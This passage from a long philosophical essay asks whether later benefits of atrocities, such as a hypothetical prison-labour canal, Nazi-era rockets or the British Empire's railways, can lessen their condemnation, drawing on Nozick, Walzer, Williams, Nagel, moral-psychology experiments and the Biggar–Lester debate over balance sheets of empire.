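Many people feel that a later good does something for the victims even if it cannot justify what happened to them, perhaps because it can help to make amends. Suppose a new government gives all the canal's tolls to the families of the dead prisoners and puts up a memorial with their names. This is decent, but it does not make the digging permissible, and the government would not be making amends if it thought the digging had been permissible. West Germany likewise acknowledged Nazi crimes, rather than defending them, when it agreed in 1952 to pay reparations to Israel.

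A justification has to be a reason that applies when someone acts, whereas compensation concerns what that person, or whoever takes over their responsibilities, owes afterwards. Paying compensation also does not show that an act was wrong. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. He is justified because he would otherwise freeze, but he still owes the owner for the furniture.

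If compensation made acts permissible, anyone rich enough could buy the right to assault people. Nozick asked why the law should not allow this, provided that the attacker pays in full. He answered partly that people would live in fear if they knew a stranger could break their arms and then pay for it, and nobody would compensate those who feared an attack that never came. Similarly, when a regime arrests people to work on its canals, far more people live in fear of arrest than are arrested.

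Most of the canal's benefits go to people other than the prisoners who dug it, so they are not even compensation for those prisoners. If the girl saved by the grain barges is a prisoner's daughter, her father might have volunteered to dig had he known what was at stake, but still nobody asked him, and the regime did not intend the grain as repayment.

### When the stakes are very high

Rights could matter a great deal without outweighing everything else combined. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people are separate may imply that a small gain to many cannot make up for killing one person, but it does not obviously imply that nothing could. Nozick himself left open whether it might be permissible to violate a right to avert a moral catastrophe, and Rawls expected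 his own priority rules to fail in the most extreme cases of injustice.

Threshold deontologists make this concession part of their theory. They hold that it is wrong to violate rights for ordinary gains, but permissible once enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist can say that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but may kill one to save a million.

The verdict on the canal depends on whether the threshold is a ratio or a fixed total. If it is a ratio of, say, a hundred people saved for each person killed, the canal would have to save two million people, which at 500 a year would take 4,000 years. It actually saves 1.25 people for each one it kills. But if the threshold is a fixed total of, say, 20,000 lives at stake, above which only consequences matter, the commander may go ahead. That seems a good reason to prefer a ratio. Any exact ratio will look arbitrary, since it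 is hard to believe that killing someone is murder if it saves ninety-nine people but a duty if it saves a hundred. A threshold deontologist can answer that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain, and that the canal falls far below it.

A work of art seems unlikely to reach such a threshold. People propose thresholds with catastrophes in mind, and an unwritten play is not a catastrophe for anyone. If Sophocles had never lived, audiences would have watched something else without knowing what they were missing. An admirer might reply that his plays have given pleasure to millions of people over more than two thousand years, and that enough pleasure must eventually outweigh a death. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would refuse to weigh benefits of that kind against killing at all. Even without his restriction, the admirer would have to tell a slave that she must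 die in the mines so that a very large number of strangers can enjoy his plays.

The destruction of an existing culture is a more difficult case. Walzer counts a threat to a community's way of life among the dangers that could make it necessary to kill innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he fails to distinguish this from the threat of massacre, although communities have often coped with foreign occupation and sometimes done fairly well under it. Even if Walzer is right, his argument is about saving a way of life that people already share, so it does not apply to a ruler who wants to give the world a new temple.

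An invention has a better chance of meeting the threshold, because some inventions save enormous numbers of lives. If killing one person were the only way to get a drug that would stop a plague from killing a hundred million, a threshold deontologist might permit it. The justification would come entirely from the lives saved, so a dull improvement to the sewers that saved as many people would also meet the threshold, while a brilliant rocket that saved nobody would not. The people deciding would also need good evidence of the plague and the cure before they killed anyone, so a discovery that nobody expected, like the one about wheat in the Dutch famine, could not have given anyone a reason to kill.

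### Dirty hands

According to threshold deontology, a leader who violates a right to prevent a large enough disaster has done nothing wrong, but on Walzer's view of dirty hands, the leader has still done wrong. One example in Walzer's 1973 article is a leader who has a suspected terrorist tortured in the hope of saving hundreds of innocent people. Walzer thinks that even if the order is right, a good leader will feel guilty about giving it and should face some penalty.

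Nielsen, who thinks the leader has chosen the lesser evil, replies that feeling guilty is not the same as being guilty. This is a strong objection if "wrong" just means "what one ought not to do", because the leader cannot have been obliged both to give the order and not to give it. But Feinberg's hiker did what he should have done, and the owner of the cabin still has a claim on him. Similarly, a leader might do what he ought to do and still wrong the man he has tortured, whose claim against torture remains even if it is outweighed. Stephen de Wijze argues that in such cases the leader and all the citizens of a democracy, including those who opposed the decision, owe the victims restitution.

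In his later work, Walzer holds that leaders may dirty their hands only when the survival of the whole community is at stake. This restriction makes the idea less useful to a regime's defender, who might otherwise invoke it to say that the crimes were terrible but had to happen. The slaves in the Athenian silver mines were not averting such a threat, and neither were the prisoners on the canal, since famine on that scale did not threaten the country's survival.

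The plea of necessity also requires that nothing else would have worked. Walzer scorned terrorists who claim they had no alternative, writing that their last resort is "just last for the sake of the excuse". The same is true of a regime that never tried paying its workers. A leader who helped create the emergency has an even weaker plea. If the villages were starving because the regime had been seizing their harvests, it could have stopped seizing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a leader who pleads necessity should try to change the circumstances that forced his choice, and that the plea is unconvincing if he doesn't.

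Some people go further than Walzer and say that morality does not apply at all in extreme danger. Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived the Belsen concentration camp, described in her diary an argument with a fellow prisoner, a professor, who told her that the need to survive had replaced morality in the camp. She rejected this because it would have meant betraying her principles to survive. It is hard to feel much sympathy for an official who uses the same excuse from the safety of an office when a prisoner in Belsen could refuse it.

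The men who shot Jews in occupied Europe and thought of it as an onerous duty did not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, though it may look as if they did. The danger they thought they were averting did not exist, since the Jewish families they shot were no threat to Germany. Also, a leader with dirty hands knows that he has wronged his victims and is in their debt, whereas these men thought that the burden was theirs and that their country should be grateful to them for bearing it.

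## The view that blame depends on intention and character

On this view, how much blame people deserve depends on what they were trying to achieve and what they were willing to do to others to achieve it. The policemen who shot Jews in occupied Europe judged themselves largely by how hard they found the killing, but someone who holds this view would judge them, and the government that sent them, by their aims and methods. A benefit that a regime neither sought nor cared about reveals nothing about its aims or methods, so it earns the regime no credit.

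The British philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar point about gratitude in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If a man's actions help his neighbour, she benefits whatever he intended, but she has reason to be grateful only if he meant to help her. Likewise, someone who treads on another person's hand by accident may hurt it as much as someone who does so out of contempt, but people resent the contempt far more.

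The idea is much older than Strawson. David Hume thought that actions deserve praise or blame only as signs of something lasting in the person who acts. Kant wrote that a good will would shine like a jewel even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything. Suppose the commander wanted the canal for moving troops to the border. The girl in the village owes her life to the barges and to the men who dug, but she owes the commander no gratitude, because he wasn't trying to help her.

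Defenders of this view can also answer the charge that critics are biased because they count a regime's remote harms but not its remote benefits. If the canal spread cholera and nobody could have foreseen it, we learn as little about the commander from those deaths as from the prevented famine, so a fair critic leaves both out of her judgment of him. But if doctors had warned him about cholera and he ignored them, the deaths count against him, because he was willing to let them happen.

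People can deserve blame even when their aims are good. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China rich, and tens of millions of people starved. Officials took grain from hungry villages to meet their quotas. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and carried on. Mao's willingness to ignore the starvation reveals more about his character than his hope of making China rich.

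This view is hard to apply to a regime, which consists of thousands of people with different motives. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have intentions. *When the Specter of the Past Haunts Current Groups* (Vallabha, Doriscar and Brandt, 2024) cites evidence that people readily see groups as having minds and intentions, and that they blame a whole group more easily when it looks like a single, close-knit agent. A historian can infer a government's aims from its orders, its budgets, and what it gave up when it had to choose, but it is often safer to ask about the aims of one ministry or official.

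### When a regime earns credit

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly that the world eradicate smallpox. His government later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the disease was gone within twenty years. The Soviet Union had its own reasons for taking part, including prestige and the risk of travellers bringing smallpox home. But the campaign's purpose was to stop people dying of smallpox, and its organisers deserve credit for that.

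The Soviet Union had crushed the Hungarian uprising two years earlier. The vaccine does not reduce the blame for that, because sending tanks into Budapest was a different act with a different aim. Similarly, if a surgeon murders his wife, no court would reduce the charge because he has saved patients.

A regime deserves no credit for the later benefits of a technology it wanted only as a tool of conquest. The German army paid for the V-2 because it wanted a weapon, so the Nazi government deserves no credit for the Moon landings. Von Braun is a harder case. He had dreamed of space travel since his teens, and the Gestapo arrested him in 1944, partly over remarks suggesting that he cared more about spaceships than about weapons. He seems to have wanted spaceflight for its own sake. Yet concentration camp prisoners built his rockets in tunnels under the Harz mountains, where thousands died, and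 he had visited the tunnels. His aim was better than his government's, but much of the blame he receives is for what he was willing to accept in pursuing it.

Conquerors sometimes help people on purpose. An occupying power might open a clinic in a mining district because sick miners dig less ore. It wants the miners to recover, but only as a farmer wants his pigs to thrive. One test is whether it would keep the clinic open after the ore ran out. If not, the occupiers may deserve credit for running a good clinic, but none for caring about the patients. A doctor who took the job because she cared about the patients does deserve that credit.

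The canal commander would also seem less blameworthy if he had built the canal to prevent a famine rather than to move troops. He would still have done wrong, since a prisoner's claim not to be worked to death does not depend on his jailer's motives. And his concern for human life would look oddly selective, because he would have cared about hungry villagers while working hungry prisoners to death.

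### Music that grew out of American slavery

Nietzsche described Greek slaves whose labor let other people make art, but enslaved people in the American South made art themselves. Their spirituals influenced gospel and the blues, which in turn influenced much of the popular music of the twentieth century. In *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called these songs "the greatest gift of the Negro people".

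Slavery was in some sense a cause of this music, since the songs are full of bondage and the hope of escape, but causing something is different from creating it. If a government jails an innocent man and he writes a great novel in his cell, the credit belongs to him and not to the jailer, even if the jailer supplied the subject and the paper.

Some slaveholders tried to stop the music, while others demanded singing. After a slave revolt in 1739, South Carolina banned enslaved people from keeping drums, which the colonists feared could carry signals. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1855 that overseers disliked a silent slave because they used singing to tell where the workers were and that the work was moving. These overseers are a better test of the view than the men who banned drums, because they did intend the singing. But they intended it as a way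 to keep track of people, and that aim earns them no credit for the melodies.

White Americans contributed in other ways. Many spirituals drew on Protestant hymns, including those of the English minister Isaac Watts. Watts deserves some credit as a source, but that credit does not extend to the man who owned the singers.

Crediting the wrong people also does some harm. In his *Narrative* of 1845, Douglass said he had been astonished to meet northerners who took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness. He heard in every tone "a testimony against slavery". If he was right, admiring the songs gives some reason to think worse of slaveholders and none to think better of them, since the songs show what sort of people they were treating as livestock.

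### Gauguin's gamble

On the view described so far, the results of an act matter only when they reveal something about the person who acted. The English philosopher Bernard Williams challenged that assumption in "Moral Luck" (1976). He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with pressing claims on him to live where he thinks he can become a great artist. The painter can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, if anything could, so any justification would have to come years later.

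If an injury on the voyage had stopped Gauguin from ever painting again, his sacrifice would have been for nothing, but that would not show he was wrong to try. He would be shown to be wrong only if he got to Tahiti, painted, and turned out to be no good. Williams called the first kind of bad luck extrinsic to the project and the second intrinsic.

A regime's defender might borrow this argument and say that the canal was also a gamble that worked. If the commander knew only that he might save a region from famine, the defender could add, then perhaps the fifty years that followed have proved him right.

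Williams's account supports the defender less than it seems to. Gauguin left home to paint, and he succeeds at painting. If his paintings had been worthless but a chemist had later found a useful drug in his pigments, the drug would not have vindicated him. A byproduct is like the drug because it was not the aim, so the argument could at most help defend a commander who dug the canal to prevent famine.

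Even the commander would face a limit that Williams himself set. Success may let Gauguin think that he chose rightly, but it need not let him justify himself to the people he left. They may still have good grounds to reproach him, and he gains no right to have them accept his explanation. If he fails, Williams added, "he will not even have anything to say". The commander would be explaining himself to 20,000 dead men, who cannot reply as Gauguin's wife could, and to their families. They have far more to reproach him with than a deserted family does.

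The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the same symposium and later expanded his reply. He questioned whether Gauguin's feelings about his success should count as moral. If success settles how Gauguin feels about his life but cannot justify him to others, his deepest feelings may simply not be moral ones. Nagel also argued that if success did justify the choice morally, Gauguin could have correctly said beforehand, "If I leave my family and become a great painter, I will be justified." Nagel found that hard to believe. A commander's claim that "if I work these men to death and the canal opens, I will be justified" is even harder to believe.

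Nagel thought that luck affects blame. In his view, a drunk driver who kills a child has done something worse than an equally drunk driver who meets nobody on the road. One of his historical examples is Neville Chamberlain, who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the Munich agreement of 1938. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but people would not remember the agreement as a great moral disaster.

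Moral luck does not settle whether an atrocity's byproducts can lessen its condemnation. If bad results can make an act worse, it seems that good results should be able to make one better. But the lucky drunk driver is less to blame because no child died, while the commander's victims are all dead. His good luck is a separate benefit to other people, and consequentialists and their opponents already disagree about whether such a benefit can be set against the deaths.

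Nagel's essay also challenges the view that blame depends on character alone. He imagined a German who moved to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there harmlessly, but who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. His character may be no better than that of a man who did become an officer. Yet people condemn the officer for what he did, and they can hardly condemn the emigrant for what he would have done. Intention and character help determine how much blame someone deserves for an atrocity, but only if the atrocity took place.

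### How people weigh good deeds against bad ones

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge the way this view recommends. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment, starts the programme, and the harm follows. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

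The chairman's attitude is identical in both stories, but 82% of those who read about the harm said he had caused it intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern in an experiment where 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill without caring whether they live. Across the two experiments, people rated the blame the harmful agents deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise the helpful ones deserved at 1.4.

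People give little credit for a benefit that someone foresaw and didn't care about, and would presumably give even less for one that nobody foresaw. Respondents' answers about harm are more surprising, because most did not separate foreseen harm from intended harm, a distinction that defenders of double effect insist on. The difference in blame and praise is easier to defend than the difference in how people use the word "intentionally". The harm would have deterred a decent person, so someone who goes ahead anyway reveals something bad about himself, whereas going ahead with a profitable plan that also happens to help reveals nothing good.

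Other experiments have tested how people judge someone who does both good and bad things. In 1974 Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum published a study subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong". Reviewing that work, Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) wrote that people rate someone who has done a very bad deed as immoral even if he has also done several very good ones.

Simple addition would not produce this. If a terrible deed scored minus 10 and each good deed plus 2, five good deeds would cancel it. People may instead take an average in which the worst deed counts extra. If it counted three times, it would take fifteen good deeds to bring the average to zero, and few people would ever do that many.

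In *Principles of moral accounting* (2021), Johnson and Ahn went further, with nine studies. The first four used ten short stories about everyday wrongs. In one, a person drops two pounds of litter and later volunteers to pick up two pounds. Participants rated how much blame or praise the person deserved overall, from −5 (most blame) to 5 (most praise), with 0 as neutral. The table gives the size of each difference as *d*, the average difference divided by how much it varied between participants.

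| Study | People recruited (analysed) | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (82) | Bad deed alone, or with an equal good deed | Much less blame with the good deed (*d* = 1.07), but the mean stayed below 0 |
| 2 | 99 (82) | Equal good deed, or one twice as large | Slightly less blame for the larger one (*d* = 0.25); both means below 0 |
| 3 | 99 (87) | Bad deed first, or good deed first | More blame when the good deed came first (*d* about 0.6) |
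| 4 | 150 (137) | Good deed that undoes the harm, a similar one elsewhere, or an unrelated one | Least blame when it undid the harm (*d* about 0.2); no clear difference between the other two |

Johnson and Ahn concluded from these results that a good deed only partly offsets a bad one, and that making the good deed bigger helps little. They also concluded that a good deed offsets more if it comes after the bad one rather than before, and if it repairs the particular harm the bad one caused.

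If people judged governments this way, the motorways would earn little credit, because much of the building came before the mass murder and roads repair none of the harm. The canal would earn little more, because it saves only slightly more people than it kills, and in Study 2 even a double repayment left the average rating slightly below zero, too close to tell apart from neutral. In all these stories the person also chose to do the good deed, often to make up for the harm, whereas a byproduct is not chosen as a good deed.

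Johnson and Ahn's explanation is that people treat the deeds as evidence of character. Someone who does harm and then good is still capable of harm, while someone who does good first may seem to have felt entitled to do harm afterwards. The later studies give this some support. In Study 9, people blamed wrongdoers slightly less if the wrongdoers had made amends out of guilt or shame than if they felt no remorse. But in Study 5, net harm predicted how much blame each story drew as well as character did, so people were also paying attention to outcomes.

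The gravest wrongs in these stories were things like fraud and racial discrimination, which are far less serious than mass murder. Johnson and Ahn say they do not know whether the same principles hold for murder. A crime might be so bad that no good deed reduces the blame at all. Their participants were Americans recruited online, who leaned liberal. The ten stories are also a small sample of the wrongs people commit, and some results were weaker when the analysis treated them as a sample.

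Making amends to the victim may affect how much punishment people assign more than the size of the harm does. In *Recompense as a factor in assigned punishment* (1985), Hommers and Anderson asked children how severely to punish a child who had ruined someone's stamps. The share of the stamps that the culprit replaced affected their answers substantially more than the number he had ruined. This fits the fourth principle, but it doesn't support the canal's defenders, because the grain went to villagers rather than to the prisoners.

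### When people's judgments go wrong

These findings do not show how people ought to judge. If most people forgave a murderer because he had built a good road, they would still be wrong. Some of the experiments suggest that people are unfair to wrongdoers.

*Moral contamination* (2023) describes experiments in which participants read about a man who impulsively runs into a burning building to rescue a child's kitten. Those who knew nothing else about him rated the morality of the rescue 6.2 out of 7. Those who had read that he had raped and assaulted seven women rated it 5.4. In a later version with 314 people, 84% of those who knew about his crimes accepted that he had no other motive. Excluding those who doubted this did not remove the difference.

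The rescue seems no less good because a rapist carried it out, since the kitten was in the same danger and he ran the same risk. Perhaps people were rating the man rather than the rescue, though the experimenters tried to rule that out by giving some participants space to add other comments. Uhlmann and Zhu argue that the harm done matters more when people judge an act, and what the act reveals about character matters more when they judge a person. Someone who keeps these judgments separate can say that a rapist did a fine thing. She can also say that a murderous government ran a good vaccination programme and still condemn its murders just as strongly.

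People did not make the reverse mistake of letting a good record reduce blame. When the man in the story shoved a child and broke the child's arm, they blamed him just as much if he volunteered at a homeless shelter. On the view in this section, a regime's good roads should likewise not reduce its blame for an atrocity.

The scale of an act may mislead people more. In four experiments with 1,617 participants, Tan, Anderson and Basu found that when two people did similar things on different scales, the difference in scale affected participants' judgments more for good acts than for bad ones. If people judged historical regimes the same way, a regime could improve its reputation by building twice as many miles of road, while killing a second million people would add little to its blame. Anyone who noticed this pattern in their own reasoning would have good reason to stop reasoning that way.

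Nearly all of this research concerns individuals. Yonas (2025), in *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms*, notes that moral psychologists have rarely studied how such judgments work between groups. The work of Vallabha and colleagues is an exception. They studied when people blame a present-day group for what its dead predecessors did, using two surveys about real events and two experiments with invented ones, each with roughly 500 to 600 people. People blamed the group more when they thought it still benefited from the crime, so a lasting benefit seems to increase condemnation of the perpetrators' heirs.

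## The dispute over drawing up balance sheets of regimes

Participants in Johnson and Ahn's experiments gave a single rating to someone who had done both harm and good. A balance sheet of a regime lists its benefits and harms and similarly combines them into an overall verdict. Many critics object only that a particular balance sheet is inaccurate or incomplete, but some think a decent person would not draw one up at all.

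### Refusing to weigh

The best-known refusal comes in Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his younger brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about cruelties to children. In one story, a general sets his hounds on an eight-year-old serf boy who has hurt a dog's paw. Ivan is willing to suppose that all suffering will one day prove part of an eternal harmony, in which the boy's mother embraces the general. He says this harmony is not worth the children's suffering, and he respectfully returns his ticket to it. He then asks whether Alyosha would agree to make everyone happy for ever if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says he would not.

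Ivan says he would keep his indignation even if he were wrong, so it does not depend on a calculation, though his talk of a price suggests that he has judged harmony not worth the suffering. His better argument is about who may accept the trade. He says the mother may forgive the general for her own suffering but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Later beneficiaries have even less right to do so. The girl who lived because of the canal can be grateful for the grain, but she cannot accept the prisoners' deaths on their behalf.

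Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would have a child tortured. A historian of the canal doesn't face such a decision, because the prisoners are already dead. She can answer no, as Alyosha does, and still want to know how many people the canal fed.

Some philosophers have defended refusing to treat certain moral questions as open. Bernard Williams wrote in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) that a person may find some acts so unthinkable that even treating them as options would seem dishonourable to him. He complained that consequentialists would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Elizabeth Anscombe had written in 1958 that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed, because he showed "a corrupt mind". Raimond Gaita argues in *A Common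 Humanity* (1999) that nobody admires an open mind about whether the earth is flat, and that some moral questions are closed in much the same way.

This argument is more persuasive about decisions than about the past. A minister who asks his officials to estimate the economic benefits of murdering a minority has already done something terrible, even if the figures put him off. Someone who hears of a massacre and immediately asks what else the killers built may be looking for an excuse, but he may also be studying the history of road-building. Refusing to answer also doesn't help people with sincere doubts. A pupil whose grandfather has told him about the Autobahns needs to hear what the roads had to do with the murders. If his teacher says only that decent people don't ask, he may conclude that she has no answer.

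The German critic Walter Benjamin objected to the idea that culture and cruelty can be entered in separate columns of a balance sheet. He wrote "On the Concept of History" in 1940, a few months before he killed himself while fleeing the Nazis. In it he says that every document of culture is also a document of barbarism. In his account, great works owe their existence to genius but also to the forced or forgotten labour of many people, and they often reach later owners as plunder. He pictured them as spoils carried in a victory procession that tramples the defeated. Nietzsche had used almost the same image, but he sympathised with the victor.

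Benjamin's remark is a good warning against listing a temple under "benefits" and the enslavement of its builders under "harms", as though the two were unrelated. But he applied it to all culture, so it does not help us distinguish a palace built by slaves from a village hall built by volunteers. For that we have to find out who built each one and on what terms.

### Incommensurable, insulting or misleading

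Critics of balance sheets often treat three complaints as one: that the goods and evils cannot be measured on a common scale, that listing them together insults the victims, and that the list is misleading. The canal regime's successors, for example, might publish a list with 20,000 deaths on one side and 25,000 lives saved, cheaper freight and a handsome new port on the other.

Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. A woman choosing between careers in law and music may think neither is better, and a slightly higher salary in law may not change her mind. If she had thought them exactly equal, the extra money would have decided it. Similarly, there may be no answer to how many deaths a handsome port is worth. But some comparisons are possible without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, although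 no unit measures creativity in both arts. So a critic can say that working 20,000 people to death was far worse than the port is good, without putting a number on either. Incommensurability is also a poor objection to comparing the deaths with the lives saved, because both are counted in lives. Anyone who rejects that comparison needs the argument from rights instead.

Whether a list insults the victims depends on who presents it, to whom and why. If an official read out the freight figures at a memorial service for the prisoners, their families would rightly be furious, but the same figures in an engineer's report would insult nobody. The insult is a reason to be careful about when to mention the figures, not evidence that they are false. Some survivors would want a complete record in any case.

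A list can also mislead even when every entry is true. It may leave out who benefited, or include a canal that might have been built without the regime. It may include the prisoners' deaths but not the fear of arrest in every town. These are errors of method, and a better historian could correct many of them. Most of the argument about the British Empire has been over such errors.

### The British Empire

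The theologian Nigel Biggar, a retired Oxford professor, published *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* in 2023. The book was a bestseller, but many historians of the empire disliked it intensely. Its conclusion gives long lists of the empire's evils and goods, which Kelly quotes in a favourable review, *Measuring the Elephant*. The evils include slavery, epidemics, the unjust displacement of native peoples, failures to prevent famine, racist contempt and unjustified military aggression. The goods include the suppression of the slave trade, regional peace, an unusually honest civil service, roads and railways, modern medicine and resistance to Nazi Germany.

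Biggar calls the goods and evils he lists "incommensurable" and does not subtract one from the other. In *Cruel Britannia?*, a review of the book, the historian and former Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption (2023) likewise says that a balance sheet of empire must have "credits and debits, but no bottom line". He thinks readers could finish the book believing that the empire was on balance very good or very bad, depending on their values, but not that there was nothing to balance.

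Even so, Biggar reaches a verdict, which he summarised in a letter in *The Economist* complaining about a review (Biggar, 2023). He wrote that the empire was not "essentially" racist and murderous, and that it contained growing humanitarian and liberal elements. He thinks these found their fullest expression between May 1940 and June 1941, when the empire and Greece were the only military opposition to Nazi Germany. This is a judgment of the empire's character, so it needs evidence that the good elements were typical and the cruelties were not, rather than a total. A list of achievements is weak evidence of that, since the honesty of a judge in Madras, for example, tells us little about what settlers were doing in Queensland.

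His admirers are less careful about totals. Kelly reads the list of goods and remarks, "Not a bad record." Yet the abolition of slavery in the empire's own colonies should not count for much, because ending a wrong does not make up for having committed it. The navy's campaign against other countries' slave ships is a better candidate for credit, since it freed people whom Britain had not enslaved. Kelly reports an estimate by the historian David Eltis that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from it over the same length of time before 1807. That spending may offset the nation's profits, but the money did not go to the people whom British ships had carried to the Caribbean. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it paid £20 million in compensation to the slave-owners and nothing to the slaves.

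The American political scientist Bruce Gilley claimed in "The Case for Colonialism" (2017) that Western colonialism was generally "both objectively beneficial and subjectively legitimate". He called it legitimate because he thought many subjects had accepted it, which he inferred from their working for colonial governments and moving to the areas those governments ruled. He also proposed that weak states invite colonisers back. The journal withdrew the article after its editor received threats of violence. Because Gilley claims that the benefits exceeded the harms, he has to show what would have happened without colonial rule. His evidence of legitimacy is also shaky, because people can rely on a government without endorsing it, as when a farmer sends his son to a government school because the district has no other.

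Kristian Niemietz, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, asks in *Imperial Measurement* (2024) whether the empire made Britain rich. He concludes that Britain's overall gain was modest at best and that the empire may well have lost money. He also finds evidence that colonialism and slavery did lasting damage to institutions in the colonies. His book is therefore a poor source for anyone who wants to defend the empire by its benefits. If the empire did lose money, Britain would be no less guilty of conquering a quarter of the world.

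### Lester's case against the method

Alan Lester, a historical geographer at the University of Sussex, has been the most persistent critic of this method. He set out his objection years before Biggar's book, during the controversy over the statue of Cecil Rhodes in Oxford. Lester argued in *Time to Throw out the Balance Sheet* that such lists treat the good as "always structural" and the bad as "always specific". The benefits listed are lasting things that seem to have reached everyone, such as railways, schools and the rule of law, while the harms are episodes that seem like lapses, such as the Amritsar massacre of 1919 or the camps of the Boer War.

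Lester then goes through the benefits usually credited to British rule. Railways helped merchants and settlers get goods to port and helped governments put down resistance. Black passengers generally could not travel on the same terms as white ones, and Gandhi's political awakening came when he was thrown out of a whites-only railway carriage in South Africa. Government schools mostly did not admit "natives", and the missions left to educate them reached only a tiny proportion. British merchants invoked free trade most loudly when they wanted to sell smuggled opium in China. India did not have universal suffrage until 1950, after the British had left. Turning to the harms, he argues that nothing could be more structural than a colour bar.

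This is a strong criticism of most popular lists, but a better list could avoid most of it. A historian could add a column for who benefited and count the colour bar among the lasting harms. Lester anticipates this reply and says that he does not simply want to shift the balance between good and bad. He thinks the effects of empire were too complicated and too much a part of daily life for any such measure, and he would rather historians told many stories about different people in different places. He adds that it is much easier to hear from those who did well out of the empire than from those who suffered.

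Historians also have to select stories, though. One with room for twenty can't responsibly decide how many should be about prosperous merchants and how many about famine victims without some idea of how many there were of each. Lester seems to accept this, since he asks readers to keep in mind the uneven numbers of "winners" and "losers", which is at least the beginning of a tally.

Lester attacked Biggar's book in *The British Empire in the Culture War*, a very long review for the *Journal of Imperial and Commonwealth History*. The review says that historians have not ignored the benefits of empire but have asked who received them, and that their job is explaining events, "not allocating collective virtue or blame". It also gives nine examples of Biggar misusing sources and observes that all nine favour his argument, whereas innocent mistakes tend to be random. If each mistake were equally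 likely to help either side, the chance of all nine favouring his argument would be one in 512. But Lester chose the nine as illustrations, and a critic looking for mistakes that favour Biggar's argument will find that kind. The pattern would be much better evidence if Lester had listed every mistake in the book.

Biggar (2023), replying in *On Colonialism*, conceded three minor points but said that none was vital to his argument. He also pointed to page 276 of his book, which summarises the empire's evils. Lester (2023), answering him in a piece of the same title, wrote that this page would have to be very weighty to balance the other 428. He thought it read more like mitigation than analysis, because Biggar goes on to say there that the empire had nothing equivalent to Nazi death camps or the Soviet Gulag. That comparison is true, and it is relevant if someone has claimed that the empire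 was as bad as the Nazis, but it does not help in judging the empire itself.

Biggar has a fair reply to the claim that historians do not allocate blame. *Partisanship and Parochialism in the History of the British Empire*, a review of an essay collection Lester edited against him, argues that historians of the empire constantly make ethical judgments without admitting it or explaining their basis. The reviewer, who has known Biggar for over 25 years, wants historians to state their ethical framework, take account of the period and consider the alternatives available at the time. He doubts that Biggar met this standard, and thinks Biggar cared so much about motives that he excused violence and dispossession that people had condemned when they happened.

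In *The Debate on British Colonialism*, Lester (2023) holds that no form of colonialism ever developed without "great, unprovoked, violence", and that colonialism is by nature incompatible with many present-day ideals of justice. This is a moral judgment about the institution and, like Biggar's, it doesn't depend on a balance sheet. The two disagree mainly about what the empire was typically like, which is a question for archival research.

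Lester made similar complaints about Niemietz in *Imperial Mismeasurement*. He agrees that the economic data are patchy and that colonialism damaged institutions in the colonies. But he says that Niemietz relied on 1980s papers by Patrick O'Brien, who later gave the empire a larger role in Britain's growth, and that money cannot measure everything colonialism did. The objection about money would matter more if Niemietz had offered a moral verdict.

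Many practical questions about the British Empire can be settled without judging it as a whole. In 2013 the British government agreed to pay about £20 million to 5,228 Kenyans whom colonial officials had mistreated during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. The claimants had to show what had happened to them in the camps, and it would have been absurd for the government's lawyers to reply by citing a benefit of colonial rule, such as the railway.

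### Verdicts by governments

Governments sometimes issue such verdicts, usually on their own past. In June 1981 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history since 1949. It says that Mao Zedong made gross mistakes in the Cultural Revolution, but that his merits were primary and his errors secondary. People often summarise the verdict as "70 per cent good, 30 per cent bad", though the resolution gives no percentages. It says that the Great Leap Forward and other errors caused serious losses to the country and the people, but gives no figure for the millions who starved.

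In the resolution, the Party judged Mao mainly by his contribution to the revolution, a standard it had set itself. The families of villagers who starved had no say in how much weight those deaths received. Deng Xiaoping, who supervised the drafting, was frank about the reason for restraint, telling the drafters in 1980 that exaggerating Mao's mistakes would discredit the Party and the state. The resolution let the Party rehabilitate victims and abandon Mao's policies without giving up its claim to rule. That was a reason to publish the verdict, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is correct.

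A French law of 23 February 2005 required school programmes to acknowledge "the positive role" of the French presence overseas. The law was passed largely to recognise French settlers and soldiers who had left North Africa. Historians petitioned against it, saying it imposed an official history and ignored massacres and slavery. President Jacques Chirac then asked the Constitutional Council whether the clause belonged in a statute. The Council ruled in January 2006 that the content of school programmes was a matter for government regulation, and a decree removed the clause two weeks later.

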